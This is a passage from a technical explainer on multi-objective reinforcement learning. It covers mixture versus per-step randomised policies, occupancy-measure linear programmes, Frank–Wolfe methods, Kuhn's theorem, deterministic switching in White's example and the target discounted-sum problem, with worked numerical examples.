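For constrained problems, the bound means that a mixture needs one policy for the quantity to be optimised and at most one more for each limit. Space Traders has a single limit, on the success rate, and its best mixture contains two policies. Roijers and colleagues report a similar result by Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) for policies that change over time. If any policy can meet all M limits, there is an optimal policy that takes at most M random actions and then becomes deterministic and stationary.

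### When the objectives are not sums of rewards

All these bounds assume a finite set of corners, but some natural objectives produce infinitely many. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, allow almost any numerical measure of a whole run, such as whether the agent reached its goal before a deadline. They prove that if every strategy has a finite expected payoff on each of d measures, then a mixture of at most d + 1 pure strategies (deterministic policies that may use memory) can exactly match any achievable vector of expected payoffs. If some expected payoffs are infinite, such mixtures can still approximate any achievable vector.

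Mixing is needed, for example, when a commuter can cycle to work or take the train, which a strike often delays. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 units of time as often as possible and to have a short average journey. No pure strategy gets the commuter there on time more than 90% of the time with an average journey below 27, but a mixture of two strategies meets both targets. One always waits for the train. The other tries the train twice and then cycles, which requires memory because the commuter must count the attempts.

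Main and Randour also construct a process in which weighted sums cannot identify every corner. Its pure strategies include an infinite sequence with expected payoffs (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and so on, approaching (1, 2). Two further strategies achieve (1, 2) and (0, 2) respectively. The point (1, 2) is a Pareto-optimal corner, but no weighted sum makes it the unique best. If the first payoff has any positive weight, some member of the sequence scores higher, and if it has none, (1, 2) ties with (0, 2). This cannot happen in the finite setting of Luo and Pappas, who prove that each Pareto-optimal corner is best for some strictly positive weights.

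One can still single out (1, 2) by maximising the second payoff and using the first only to break ties. Main and Randour prove that when payoffs are strictly ranked like this, some pure strategy does at least as well as any given random strategy, again provided that expected payoffs are finite. Randomising therefore doesn't help someone who would never trade a more important objective for a less important one.

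### Solving for the optimum in one step

A mixture needs few policies, but a process may have an enormous number of candidates. Occupancy measures make it possible to find the optimum without listing them. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, write the requirements for a discounted process as follows. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares cannot be negative, and for every state s they must satisfy

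Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all earlier states s′ and actions a′. The left side is how often the agent is in s. The right side counts starts there and arrivals from elsewhere. Any shares that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. The expected return is Σ d(s, a)R(s, a)/(1 − γ), which gives the convex optimisation problem, or convex programme, mentioned earlier.

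Space Traders shows the programme at work, without discounting. Let x_I, x_D and x_T be the probabilities that the ship takes each route out, and y_I, y_D and y_T the probabilities that it takes each route back. The programme minimises the average time,

12x_I + 5.5x_D + 10y_I + 7.9y_D,

subject to three conditions:

- x_I + x_D + x_T = 1, because every ship sets out
- y_I + y_D + y_T = x_I + 0.9x_D + 0.85x_T, because only ships that survive the outward leg fly back
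- y_I + 0.9y_D + 0.85y_T ≥ 0.88, which is the success requirement

The solution is x_T = 0.8, x_I = 0.2 and y_I = 0.88, and every other variable is 0. The average time is 2.4 + 8.8 = 11.2, as in the mixture of TI and II. One can read the solution as that mixture, or divide each value by the total for its state to get per-step probabilities.

The choice of variables makes the problem tractable. Hazan and colleagues give an example in which a concave function of the state frequencies is not concave in the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of the probabilities of several choices. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about the parameters of a learned policy. Someone who adjusts those parameters directly loses the guarantee that any local maximum is also the global maximum.

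The programme has one variable for every state-action pair and requires the transition probabilities. Hazan and colleagues give chess and Go as examples with far too many states, and Atari games as examples where the transitions are unknown.

### Frank–Wolfe: one ordinary problem per round

The Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, replaces the large programme with a series of ordinary single-reward problems. Hazan and colleagues used it to make an agent visit all states as evenly as possible. For a utility of the expected return, each round has four steps:

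1. Estimate the expected return of the current mixture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the utility at that point and use it as weights for the objectives.
3. Find the best policy for this weighted sum with any single-reward method.
4. Add this policy to the mixture and scale down the other probabilities to make room.

The gradient gives more weight to objectives on which an extra unit would add more utility, so each new policy tends to make up for what the mixture lacks.

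One can follow the method by hand with the three options A (3, 0), B (0, 3) and C (1, 1) and the utility √v₁ + √v₂. The weights are 1/(2√v₁) and 1/(2√v₂). The example starts with C and gives all the policies found so far equal probability.

| Policies in the list | Newest policy | Average return | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (the start) | (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| 2 | A | (2, 0.5) | 2.12 |
| 3 | B | (1.33, 1.33) | 2.31 |
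| 4 | A | (1.75, 1) | 2.32 |
| 5 | B | (1.4, 1.4) | 2.37 |

At (1, 1) the weights are equal, so A and B tie with a score of 1.5, and the table uses A. At (2, 0.5) the second objective has twice the weight of the first, and B scores 2.12 against 1.06 for A and C. From then on A and B alternate, and the average approaches (1.5, 1.5), where the utility is 2.45. After K rounds the shortfall in utility is roughly 0.41/K. It never reaches zero because C, a poor choice here, stays in the list and has probability 1/K.

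Other step sizes reduce the influence of a bad starting policy. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes a line search, which gives each new policy the probability that raises the utility most. In the example, B would enter with probability 0.47 instead of one third, and the utility after three policies would be 2.32 instead of 2.31. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) applies Frank–Wolfe to warehouse planning with a step of 2/(1 + w) in round w. The first step is 1, which removes the starting policy from the mixture. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of actions, solves each round's single-reward problem.

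The warehouse algorithm also has a stopping rule, which compares the weighted score of the new policy with that of the current mixture. Because the utility is concave, the mixture's utility is below the optimum by at most this difference. At (1.4, 1.4), the new policy scores 1.268 and the mixture 1.183, so the mixture's utility is at most 0.085 below the optimum. The actual shortfall is 0.083. An agent can make this check without knowing the optimum, but it must solve the single-reward problem exactly.

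Hazan and colleagues prove how many rounds are enough when each new policy enters with a fixed probability η. Each round removes a fraction η of the remaining shortfall and adds an error of at most η²β, where β measures how fast the gradient can change, plus errors from imperfect planning and estimation. To get within ε of the optimum, it is enough to run

10(β/ε) log(10B/ε)

rounds, where B bounds the gradient. With β = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 461 rounds. The number of states does not appear in the formula, although each round is harder in a larger process. The proof requires a gradient that stays bounded and changes smoothly, and the square root fails this at 0, where its slope is infinite. Hazan and colleagues face the same problem with entropy, their measure of evenness, and solve it by adding a small constant inside the logarithm.

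### Why the last policy is not the answer

Even if the rounds eventually find the right weights, the agent cannot in general discard the list and keep only the last policy. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, showing that for some concave objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the objective. In the three-option example, the two weights are equal at the optimum, so A, B and every mixture of the two have the same score. A single-reward method may return A, which has a utility of 1.73. The weights determine which policies belong in the mixture but not how often to draw each. Mertens and colleagues mention adding concave terms to the rewards as an alternative to mixing.

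Zahavy and colleagues treat the procedure as a game in which one player sets the weights and the other chooses a policy for the resulting reward. If both players' average regret (their loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight) falls to zero, the average of the policies approaches an optimum. The hand calculation above is the case where the first player always uses the gradient at the current average. For several standard pairs of strategies, the shortfall after K rounds is at most of order 1/√K.

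Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use the same idea to bring the expected return vector into a given convex set. The weights point from the set towards the current returns, and in each round they look for a policy that reduces the weighted score. Unlike in the hand calculation, the weights change gradually, as the multipliers do in Lagrangian learning. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies found, and its distance from the set also falls as 1/√K, apart from errors in solving each round's problem and estimating its returns. To maximise a reward as well, one can search for the highest reward the constraints allow. In a grid world, they limited the length of the agent's path and its chance of hitting a rock. Their method was competitive with an earlier algorithm on these limits and also handled a requirement to spread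 visits across the grid, which the earlier algorithm could not express.

### Long lists and short ones

In later work, *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) runs Frank–Wolfe updates on N agents at once and proves faster convergence, by a factor that scales with 1/N. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities but has a list of features that describe them compactly. In each round, the agent collects data, estimates the current gradient and improves its policy by one step, instead of solving a full problem. The final output is a mixture that draws uniformly from all K policies. By Jensen's inequality, its shortfall is at most the average shortfall of those policies.

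The more efficient version reuses old data and collects one episode per round. It needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes to get within ε of the optimum, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. The mixture contains one policy per learning episode, so for ε = 0.01 it contains about 10,000 policies, ignoring constants. Each policy may itself randomise at every step, so it need not be a corner of the hull.

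A much shorter list is often enough. If the utility depends only on d expected returns, then by Carathéodory's theorem at most d + 1 of the policies, with suitable probabilities, have the same average returns as the whole list. This limit grows with d. Hazan and colleagues' entropy objective depends on how often the agent visits each state, so its limit is the number of states.

The learner can also recalculate the probabilities instead of keeping those from the rounds. In the three-option example, the list contains C, A and B after three rounds, and equal probabilities give a utility of 2.31. Maximising the utility over all probabilities for these three policies gives A and B a probability of one half each and C zero. This mixture has an average return of (1.5, 1.5), which the equal-probability version approaches but never reaches.

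## Is drawing a policy at the start the same as randomising at every step?

A per-step randomised policy is simpler to store than a mixture because it needs only one set of action probabilities for each state. An agent without memory can match the mixture's expected return this way when rewards are discounted, but its individual episodes may turn out very differently. An agent with memory can randomise at every step and give every possible episode the same probability as the mixture does.

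### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists call a mixture policy a mixed strategy. A behavioural strategy draws an action at every step, with probabilities that may depend on everything that has happened so far. By Kuhn's theorem, a player who never forgets what they have seen and done can replace any strategy of one kind with one of the other kind without changing the probability of any course of play. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, traces the theorem to Kuhn for games on finite trees and to Aumann for infinite games. The theorem also covers Markov decision processes, because they are games with one player.

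The conversion from a mixture works like updating on evidence. As Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, explain, the probability of taking action a after a history h is

P(drawing a policy that fits h and then takes a) / P(drawing a policy that fits h).

Suppose an agent stays in one state and chooses between A and B. At the start, the mixture draws "always A" with probability 1/2, "A once, then always B" with probability 1/4, or "always B" with probability 1/4. The step-by-step version takes A first with probability 3/4. The two policies that start with A have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, so after A it takes A again with probability 2/3. From then on it repeats its second action. After an initial B, it always takes B. The chance of an episode with only A is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as in the mixture. Every episode has the same probability in both versions, so they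 have the same score under SER, ESR and any other criterion.

Converting per-step randomisation into a single draw at the start can require a very large number of policies. Flipping a fair coin between A and B at each of three steps is the same as drawing one of eight fixed sequences, each with probability 1/8. For 100 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰, and all but two of them, "always A" and "always B", are nonstationary. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, note that a per-step randomised policy need not be equivalent to any mixture of stationary policies. In this example, a draw between "always A" and "always B" can't produce an A followed by a B, but the coin flips can.

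### Matching the average without a memory

A stationary policy cannot repeat its first action, because it doesn't know what that action was. To match a mixture's expected return, however, it only has to match the mixture's occupancy measure. Let the mixture draw policy i with probability pᵢ, let dᵢ(s, a) be how often policy i takes action a in state s, and let dᵢ(s) be how often it is in s at all. The matching policy is

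π(a|s) = Σ pᵢdᵢ(s, a) / Σ pᵢdᵢ(s).

In words, π(a|s) is the share of the mixture's time in s that it spends taking a. If the mixture never visits s, any action works there.

This works because the equations that every occupancy measure satisfies are linear, so the mixture's averaged frequencies satisfy them as well. With the action probabilities fixed and a discount factor below 1, the equations have only one solution for how often the agent is in each state. The averaged frequencies solve them for the new policy's action probabilities, so they must be the new policy's frequencies. Randomised stationary policies can therefore produce every occupancy measure that any policy can, which Denardo and colleagues describe as well known. For episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discount, the same calculation works if the state includes the number of steps taken.

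A tempting shortcut is to average the action probabilities, which is wrong. Suppose two policies are equally likely in the mixture. One takes a road that reaches a town 10% of the time, and there it chooses X, which pays (10, 0). The other takes a road that reaches the same town 90% of the time, and there it chooses Y, which pays (0, 10). Nothing else pays, and no episode visits the town twice. The mixture's expected return is

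0.5 × 0.1 × (10, 0) + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0, 10) = (0.5, 4.5).

An agent that picks each road half the time also reaches the town half the time. If it then chooses X and Y equally often, its expected return is (2.5, 2.5). The formula instead gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 90% for choosing Y, and the expected return is then (0.5, 4.5). Arriving in the town makes it more likely that the mixture drew the second policy, and averaging the action probabilities doesn't account for this.

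The correction also matters when a choice affects how long the agent stays. Suppose there is a single state, where the agent can stay for a reward of (1, 0) or end the episode by leaving for a reward of (0, 5). With a discount factor of 0.9, always staying returns (10, 0) and leaving at once returns (0, 5). Choosing between these two policies with a fair coin at the start gives an expected return of (5, 2.5). Flipping the coin at every step gives (0.91, 4.55), because the agent gets a new chance to leave each time. The policy that stays makes 10 discounted visits to the state and the policy that leaves makes 1, so the formula gives a probability of staying of 10/11.

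Denardo and colleagues give the reverse rule for a single state, which turns action probabilities into mixture probabilities. It divides each action's probability by the discounted number of visits to the state under the policy that always takes that action there, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the fair coin, 0.5/10 and 0.5/1 rescale to 1/11 and 10/11. Tossing a fair coin at every step therefore gives the same expected return as drawing "always stay" at the start with a probability of about 9%.

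### Equal averages, unequal episodes

In an example episode of 100 undiscounted steps in one state, action A gives a reward of (3, 0) and action B gives (0, 3). The mixture uses one fair coin toss at the start to choose between all A and all B. The per-step policy uses a new fair coin toss at every step to choose between A and B. The table shows the scores of both policies under the utility √v₁ + √v₂.

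| | One toss per episode | One toss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first objective | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of the first objective | 150 | 15 |
| SER: u(E[G]) | 24.49 | 24.49 |
| ESR: E[u(G)] | 17.32 | 24.46 |

Under the mixture, the first objective ends at either 300 or 0. With a coin toss at every step, it ends between 120 and 180 in about 96% of episodes. The standard deviation for n steps is 1.5n under the mixture and 1.5√n under the per-step coin toss, so the gap widens with longer episodes. SER gives no reason to prefer either policy, but someone who lives through only one episode would have a strong reason to prefer one over the other.

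Randomising at every step can also make returns vary more than drawing a policy at the start. Suppose the agent makes two stops and chooses A or B at each, with the same payments. A fair draw between "A then B" and "B then A" returns (3, 3) in every episode. The conversion formula turns this mixture into a fair coin toss at each stop, which returns (6, 0) a quarter of the time and (0, 6) another quarter. The mean is still (3, 3), but some episodes are unbalanced because the second choice no longer depends on the first.

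In some problems, the two forms coincide. The two policies in the best Space Traders mixture, TI and II, differ only in the route out, which the ship chooses once. The conversion formula has the ship teleport out with probability 0.8, take the indirect route out with probability 0.2, and always take the indirect route back. Drawing a policy at the start of the episode is then the same as drawing the route in the first state, so every episode has the same probability under both forms. This equivalence depends on the ship making the choice only once. In the 100-step example, the two policies also differ in a single state, but the agent is in that state 100 times.

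### How many states need randomising?

A per-step policy rarely needs to randomise in every state. In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) consider problems with discounted rewards and M constraints. They prove that if any policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, so it randomises in at most M states.

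For a finite process, this bound follows from counting. The problem is a linear programme over occupancy measures, and if such a programme has a solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints. There is one equation for each of the n states and one constraint for each of the M limits, so at most n + M state-action pairs have a positive frequency. If the agent visits every state, n of these pairs supply one action per state, leaving at most M others. Space Traders has two states and one limit, and its solution has three nonzero frequencies.

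The same bound applies when utility is an increasing function of K expected returns. Maximising one objective while keeping the other K − 1 at least as high as in the best achievable return vector is a constrained problem with K − 1 limits. Its solution is at least as good as that vector on every objective, so K − 1 extra actions are enough. With two objectives, the agent needs to randomise in only one state, between two actions, however many states the process has.

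A policy that randomises in only one state can still make many random draws, because the agent may keep returning to that state. The time-varying policies mentioned earlier avoid this by becoming deterministic after at most M random actions. Feinberg and Shwartz call this property aesthetically pleasing. It can be a drawback in a single episode, since the repeated tosses in the 100-step example kept the result close to the average.

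In some processes, the agent never needs to randomise. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, show this for processes in which no single state ever has a positive probability, for example because the state includes a continuous measurement. For every policy in such a process, there is a stationary deterministic policy with the same expected returns. Roughly speaking, the agent can use the far decimal places of the measurement as a source of randomness.

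### From action probabilities back to a short list

If only expected returns have to match, the list of policies can be much shorter than the one Kuhn's theorem requires. Denardo and colleagues prove that a stationary policy with m extra actions has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of at most m + 1 stationary deterministic policies, and that these policies can be ordered so that consecutive ones differ in exactly one state. Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes*, give an efficient algorithm for finding such a list. To solve a constrained problem, one can therefore compute an optimal stationary policy and then split it into deterministic ones.

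The algorithm is easy to follow when the agent visits each state once. Suppose the agent takes A with probability 0.7 at the first stop and 0.4 at the second. The algorithm starts with the policy AA, which takes A at both stops, and gives it as much probability as possible, which is 0.4. That accounts for all the probability of A at the second stop, so the algorithm switches that stop to B. The policy AB then gets the remaining 0.3 of A at the first stop, and BB gets the last 0.3. These three policies reproduce the average, but reproducing the chance of every episode takes all four, with AA at 0.28, AB at 0.42, BA at 0.12 and BB at 0.18. With a random choice between two actions at each of ten stops, the number of policies would be 11 for the average and 1,024 for the chance of every episode.

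The list is not unique, and the choice affects the returns of single episodes. For a fair coin at both stops, starting the algorithm from AA gives an even draw between AA and BB, which returns (6, 0) or (0, 6). Starting from AB gives an even draw between AB and BA, which always returns (3, 3). If single episodes matter, it helps to check which mixture the algorithm produces.

### Where the equivalence fails

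Kuhn's theorem allows infinite lists and unlimited memory, which no real controller has. Main and Randour show that without them, drawing a policy at the start can differ from randomising at every step. In their example, the process never ends and has only one state, and an agent with no memory tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step. The agent has a 1/2ᵏ chance of following any given sequence for k steps, so each infinite sequence has probability zero. A mixture of finitely many deterministic policies gives at least one infinite sequence a positive probability, so it cannot have the same distribution over episodes.

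In the other direction, every finite mixture of finite-memory policies has a finite-memory counterpart that randomises at every step, but the memory can grow exponentially. The agent has to track which policies in the mixture still fit its history and which memory state each would now be in. If the mixture uses 10 memory states and may start in any of them, Main and Randour's construction needs up to 11¹⁰ states, or about 26 billion. They prove that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. An agent that can randomise at the start avoids this growth by remembering which policy it drew.

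Combining the two kinds of randomness can achieve more than either alone. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start. On heads it plays B forever, and on tails it tosses a fresh coin between A and B at every step. To imitate this without the initial toss, an agent would have to play A with probability 1/4 at first, then 1/6 after one B, 1/10 after two and 1/18 after three. The probability would keep falling towards zero with each further B but never reach it. An agent with finite memory can use only finitely many probabilities, so if it always leaves some chance of A, that chance stays above some fixed positive level and it is certain to play A eventually. It therefore can't match the original agent, which never plays A in half of its episodes.

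These limits concern the distribution over episodes. The conversion to a stationary policy, which preserves only expected returns, is also limited because its proof requires discounting. In the example with staying and leaving, matching a fair draw requires staying with probability 10/11 when the discount factor is 0.9, and 100/101 when it is 0.99. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (Feinberg and Sonin, 1996) constructs undiscounted processes in which no stationary policy, random or not, matches the occupancy measure of a given nonstationary one. According to *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, the best policy for long-run averages under constraints may also have to be both random and nonstationary.

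### Learning one randomised policy

Stationary randomised policies can achieve every point in the hull, so a learner could train one such policy instead of collecting a list of policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves directly that the expected returns of these policies form a convex set. Lu, Herman and Yu write there that researchers had long believed the set was irregular, but they also show that its convexity follows from older work on occupancy measures.

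Their running example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5, and each state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. In the first state, the two actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1). In the second, they give (10, 1) and (5, 2). An agent that starts in the first state makes an expected 1.5 discounted visits to it and 0.5 to the second, so the four deterministic policies have expected returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). The first three are corners of the upper boundary, and reaching any other point on the boundary requires randomising.

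Lu and colleagues use the example to show why learners miss these points. Maximising a weighted sum of the objectives selects a random policy only when two corners tie, which here happens at just two ratios of the weights, 1:1 and 1:5. Even then, as in the three-option example, the weights don't determine which point on the edge the learner returns. Improving the policy one state at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin in both states returns (8.25, 5.25). From there, changing the probabilities in only one state always lowers one of the objectives, but changing them in both states can raise both objectives. For example, taking the (10, 1) action every time and the (1, 5) action 60% of the time returns (8.9, 5.6).

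As a remedy, they add an entropy bonus to the rewards, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Each set of weights then has a single best return, which changes smoothly with the weights. The bonus also causes some distortion. In the three-option problem with returns (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), equal weights and a bonus of strength 0.2, the agent still picks the third option about 4% of the time and averages (1.48, 1.48) instead of (1.5, 1.5). With strength 1 it averages (1.38, 1.38). On four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm earned higher weighted returns than earlier methods and varied less between training runs. They varied the bonus strength on only one of these tasks, where too strong a bonus lowered the final result.

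In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) avoid the distortion by replacing weighted sums with a concave utility. This utility is the negative of a smoothed maximum of the weighted shortfalls from a target, which is at least as high as anything achievable on each objective. With returns of (3, 0) and (0, 3), a target of (3, 3) and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the best return is close to (2, 1), where the two weighted shortfalls are equal. A weighted sum with the same weights would select (3, 0). For finite processes, they prove that each set of positive weights has exactly one best return vector, that these vectors make up the whole Pareto-optimal boundary, and that they change continuously with the weights.

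Like Frank–Wolfe, their algorithm uses the gradient of the utility as weights in every round. It then adjusts the current policy, with a penalty for large changes, whereas Frank–Wolfe adds a new policy to a list. If two actions tie under the current weights, their relative probabilities don't change, so the final policy can randomise between actions and the agent can discard the earlier policies. After k rounds, the shortfall in utility is at most of order 1/k.

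Kubo and colleagues then train one neural network that takes the user's weights as an input and outputs action probabilities. The proofs do not cover this version. On eight benchmark tasks, it had the best average rank for hypervolume among recent methods. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of returns a set of policies dominates. Like the utility in the proofs, it depends only on expected returns, so it does not measure how much returns vary from episode to episode.

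## How much can a deterministic policy gain by changing its actions over time?

Randomising raises the utility of the expected return by balancing the objectives. Main and Randour conclude that in many multi-objective processes, randomness is useful only for this balancing. An agent that faces the same choice many times can often balance its objectives without randomness by taking different actions at different steps.

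### White's example

D. J. White's example turns the choice between (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) into a process that never ends. There is one state, and at every step the agent takes action A, B or C and receives the corresponding reward. If it starts with A and then alternates between A and B, its discounted returns are

v₁ = 3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + … = 3/(1 − γ²)

v₂ = 3γ + 3γ³ + 3γ⁵ + … = 3γ/(1 − γ²).

Always taking C returns 1/(1 − γ) on both objectives. Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), alternating returns 3/(1 + γ) times as much as C on the first objective and 3γ/(1 + γ) times as much on the second. The first ratio is always greater than 1, and the second is greater than 1 when γ exceeds 1/2. Alternating therefore Pareto-dominates C when γ exceeds 1/2, as Roijers and colleagues point out. With γ = 0.9, alternating returns (15.8, 14.2), and C returns (10, 10).

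Nothing in this process is random, so alternating between A and B gives a return of (15.8, 14.2) in every episode. With the utility √v₁ + √v₂, this policy scores 7.74 under both SER and ESR. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between "always A" and "always B" scores 7.75 under SER, because its expected return is (15, 15), but only 5.48 under ESR.

The threshold of 1/2 applies to strict alternation, but other ways of switching can dominate C at lower γ. Taking A once and then B for ever returns (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)), which dominates C for every γ from 1/3 to 2/3. Below 1/3, no deterministic policy dominates C. Suppose the agent first departs from C by taking A. From that step on, its return on the second objective is at most 3γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the 1/(1 − γ) from staying with C. The same holds for the first objective if the agent departs with B.

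A policy can still have a higher utility than C without dominating it. The table gives the SER utility for different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Always C | Alternating A and B | Best deterministic policy | Best policy of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.56 | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| 0.4 | 2.58 | 3.09 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 3.41 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
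| 0.9 | 6.32 | 7.74 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

With a discount factor of 0, only the first reward counts, so switching actions cannot help. At 0.2 and 0.4, the best deterministic policy takes A once and then B forever. At 0.5 and 0.9, switching does as well as any randomised policy.

A standard learner would not find these policies, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state. With only one state, it would pick the same action every time. Roijers and colleagues explain that the values would have to depend on the time step. This is normal when episodes have a fixed length, but a process that never ends would need infinitely many values.

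### Aiming at a chosen return

An agent can aim at any particular balance by keeping track of a single number. Let y be the discounted number of times that it takes A, so that taking A at step t (counting from 0) adds γᵗ. If the agent uses only A and B, its return is (3y, 3/(1 − γ) − 3y), and y can range from 0 (all B) to 1/(1 − γ) (all A). To reach a given y, the agent repeats two instructions:

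1. If y is at least 1, take A and subtract 1 from y. Otherwise, take B.
2. Divide y by γ.

The division rescales the remaining target to the next step's rewards, which count for less. The rule is called greedy because it takes A whenever A still fits.

When γ is at least 1/2, the greedy rule reaches every target in the range. To prove this, it is enough to show that the remainder stays between 0 and 1/(1 − γ):

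- After A, the new remainder is (y − 1)/γ. Since y was at most 1/(1 − γ), the new remainder is at most (1/(1 − γ) − 1)/γ, which equals 1/(1 − γ).
- After B, the new remainder is y/γ. Since y was below 1, this is below 1/γ, and 1/γ is at most 1/(1 − γ) because γ is at least 1 − γ.

After n steps, the discounted count of A differs from the target by γⁿ times the remainder. This difference is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

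With γ = 0.9, for example, a return of (15, 15) requires y = 5. The remainders are 5, 4.44, 3.83, 3.14, 2.38 and 1.53, so the agent takes A six times. The next remainder is 0.59, so the agent takes B five times, until the remainder reaches 1.002. It then takes A once, which leaves 0.002, and takes B for the next 59 steps. After the first 12 steps, the return on the first objective is 14.998.

A similar rule works for K actions. The agent keeps one remainder for each action, with a total of 1/(1 − γ). At each step, it takes the action with the largest remainder, subtracts 1 from that remainder, and divides all the remainders by γ, which restores their total to 1/(1 − γ). The largest remainder is always at least 1/(K(1 − γ)). If γ ≥ 1 − 1/K, this is at least 1, so subtracting 1 never makes the remainder negative. With A, B and C, a deterministic policy can therefore reach any point in the triangle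 of achievable returns when γ is at least 2/3.

Without discounting, the number of steps limits the gain, because A's share of the steps in a T-step episode must be a multiple of 1/T. With three steps, a deterministic policy can return (6, 3) but not (4.5, 4.5), so its best utility is 4.18, compared with 4.24 for the best random policy and 3.46 for always taking C. With 100 steps, alternating between A and B returns (150, 150) in every episode, whereas tossing a coin at every step in the earlier example achieved this only on average.

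### Gaps when the agent is impatient

If γ is below 1/2, the first action matters more than all later ones together. An agent that starts with B can reach a y of at most γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1, while an agent that starts with A gets at least 1. No sequence of As and Bs gives a y between these two values. With γ = 0.4, the two objectives share a total of 5, and the first can get either at most 2 or at least 3, so no sequence achieves the even split of (2.5, 2.5).

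The second action creates a smaller gap in each of the two remaining intervals, the third in each of the remaining four, and so on. With γ = 0.4, every step removes the middle fifth of each interval. After ten steps, about 11% of the original range is left, and in the limit the reachable points have total length zero. With γ = 1/3, every step removes the middle third, which produces the Cantor set, a standard example of a set with infinitely many points but no length.

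Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) prove in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* that with two actions and γ below 1/2, only one sequence of actions leads to each reachable point. They also show that if all the rewards lie on a line, the agent can reach every point between the extremes exactly when no two neighbouring rewards are further apart than γ/(1 − γ) times the distance between the extremes. Additional actions can therefore close the gaps at lower values of γ. For instance, adding a third action with reward (1.5, 1.5) to A and B halves the largest distance between neighbouring rewards, which lowers the threshold for γ from 1/2 to 1/3.

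### An open problem about exact targets

The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether an infinite sequence, with each term chosen from two given numbers, can have a discounted sum of exactly t, where all the numbers are rational. For an agent that switches between two actions, this means deciding whether it can achieve a given return exactly. Boker and colleagues, who published a first version of their paper in 2015, trace the problem to Jean-François Raskin.

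The greedy rule settles many cases. If γ is at least 1/2, every target in the range is reachable. For smaller γ, the agent can run the rule and track the remainder. If the remainder leaves the range, no sequence works. If a remainder occurs twice, the actions repeat from then on and the target is reachable. But the remainder might stay in the range forever without repeating, and no known method can recognise this in general. Boker and colleagues did not know whether this ever happens for a rational target when γ = 0.4, but they solved the problem for γ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where the remainder must eventually leave the range or repeat.

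*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (May 2026) and *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, September 2026) both describe the general problem as still open. Bertrand and colleagues solved a random version, finding the probability that a finite Markov chain (a process in which nobody makes choices) produces exactly the target sum. Their solution relies on the fact that sequences with infinitely many different remainders have probability zero in any such chain.

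They also describe a decision process in which one policy with unlimited memory always hits the target, while every policy with finite memory has probability 0 of doing so. White's example has the same property when γ = 0.9 and the target is (15, 15). The first remainder is 5, and the next is 10/9 times either 4 or 5, which gives 40/9 or 50/9. The numerator is never divisible by 3 at this or any later step, so nothing cancels and each step multiplies the denominator by 9. No remainder can occur twice, whichever sequence the agent uses to reach (15, 15). A deterministic policy with finite memory eventually repeats itself, so it can't return exactly (15, 15). Bertrand and colleagues' result on Markov chains then implies that a random policy with finite memory has probability 0 of returning it in an episode.

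For most purposes, a close approximation is good enough. An agent that follows the greedy rule for 12 steps and then always takes B gets returns of (14.998, 15.002). The difference from (15, 15) matters only if the utility jumps at the target, as it would for a user who requires at least 15 on both objectives.

### Long-run averages

So far, the agent could switch between actions without losing reward. In larger processes, it may have to travel between states to earn different rewards. Suppose there are two places, east and west, and the agent starts in the east. It receives (1, 0) for each step it stays in the east, (0, 1) for each step it stays in the west, and (0, 0) for moving between them, which takes one step. The agent's objective is a high average reward per step over an endless run.

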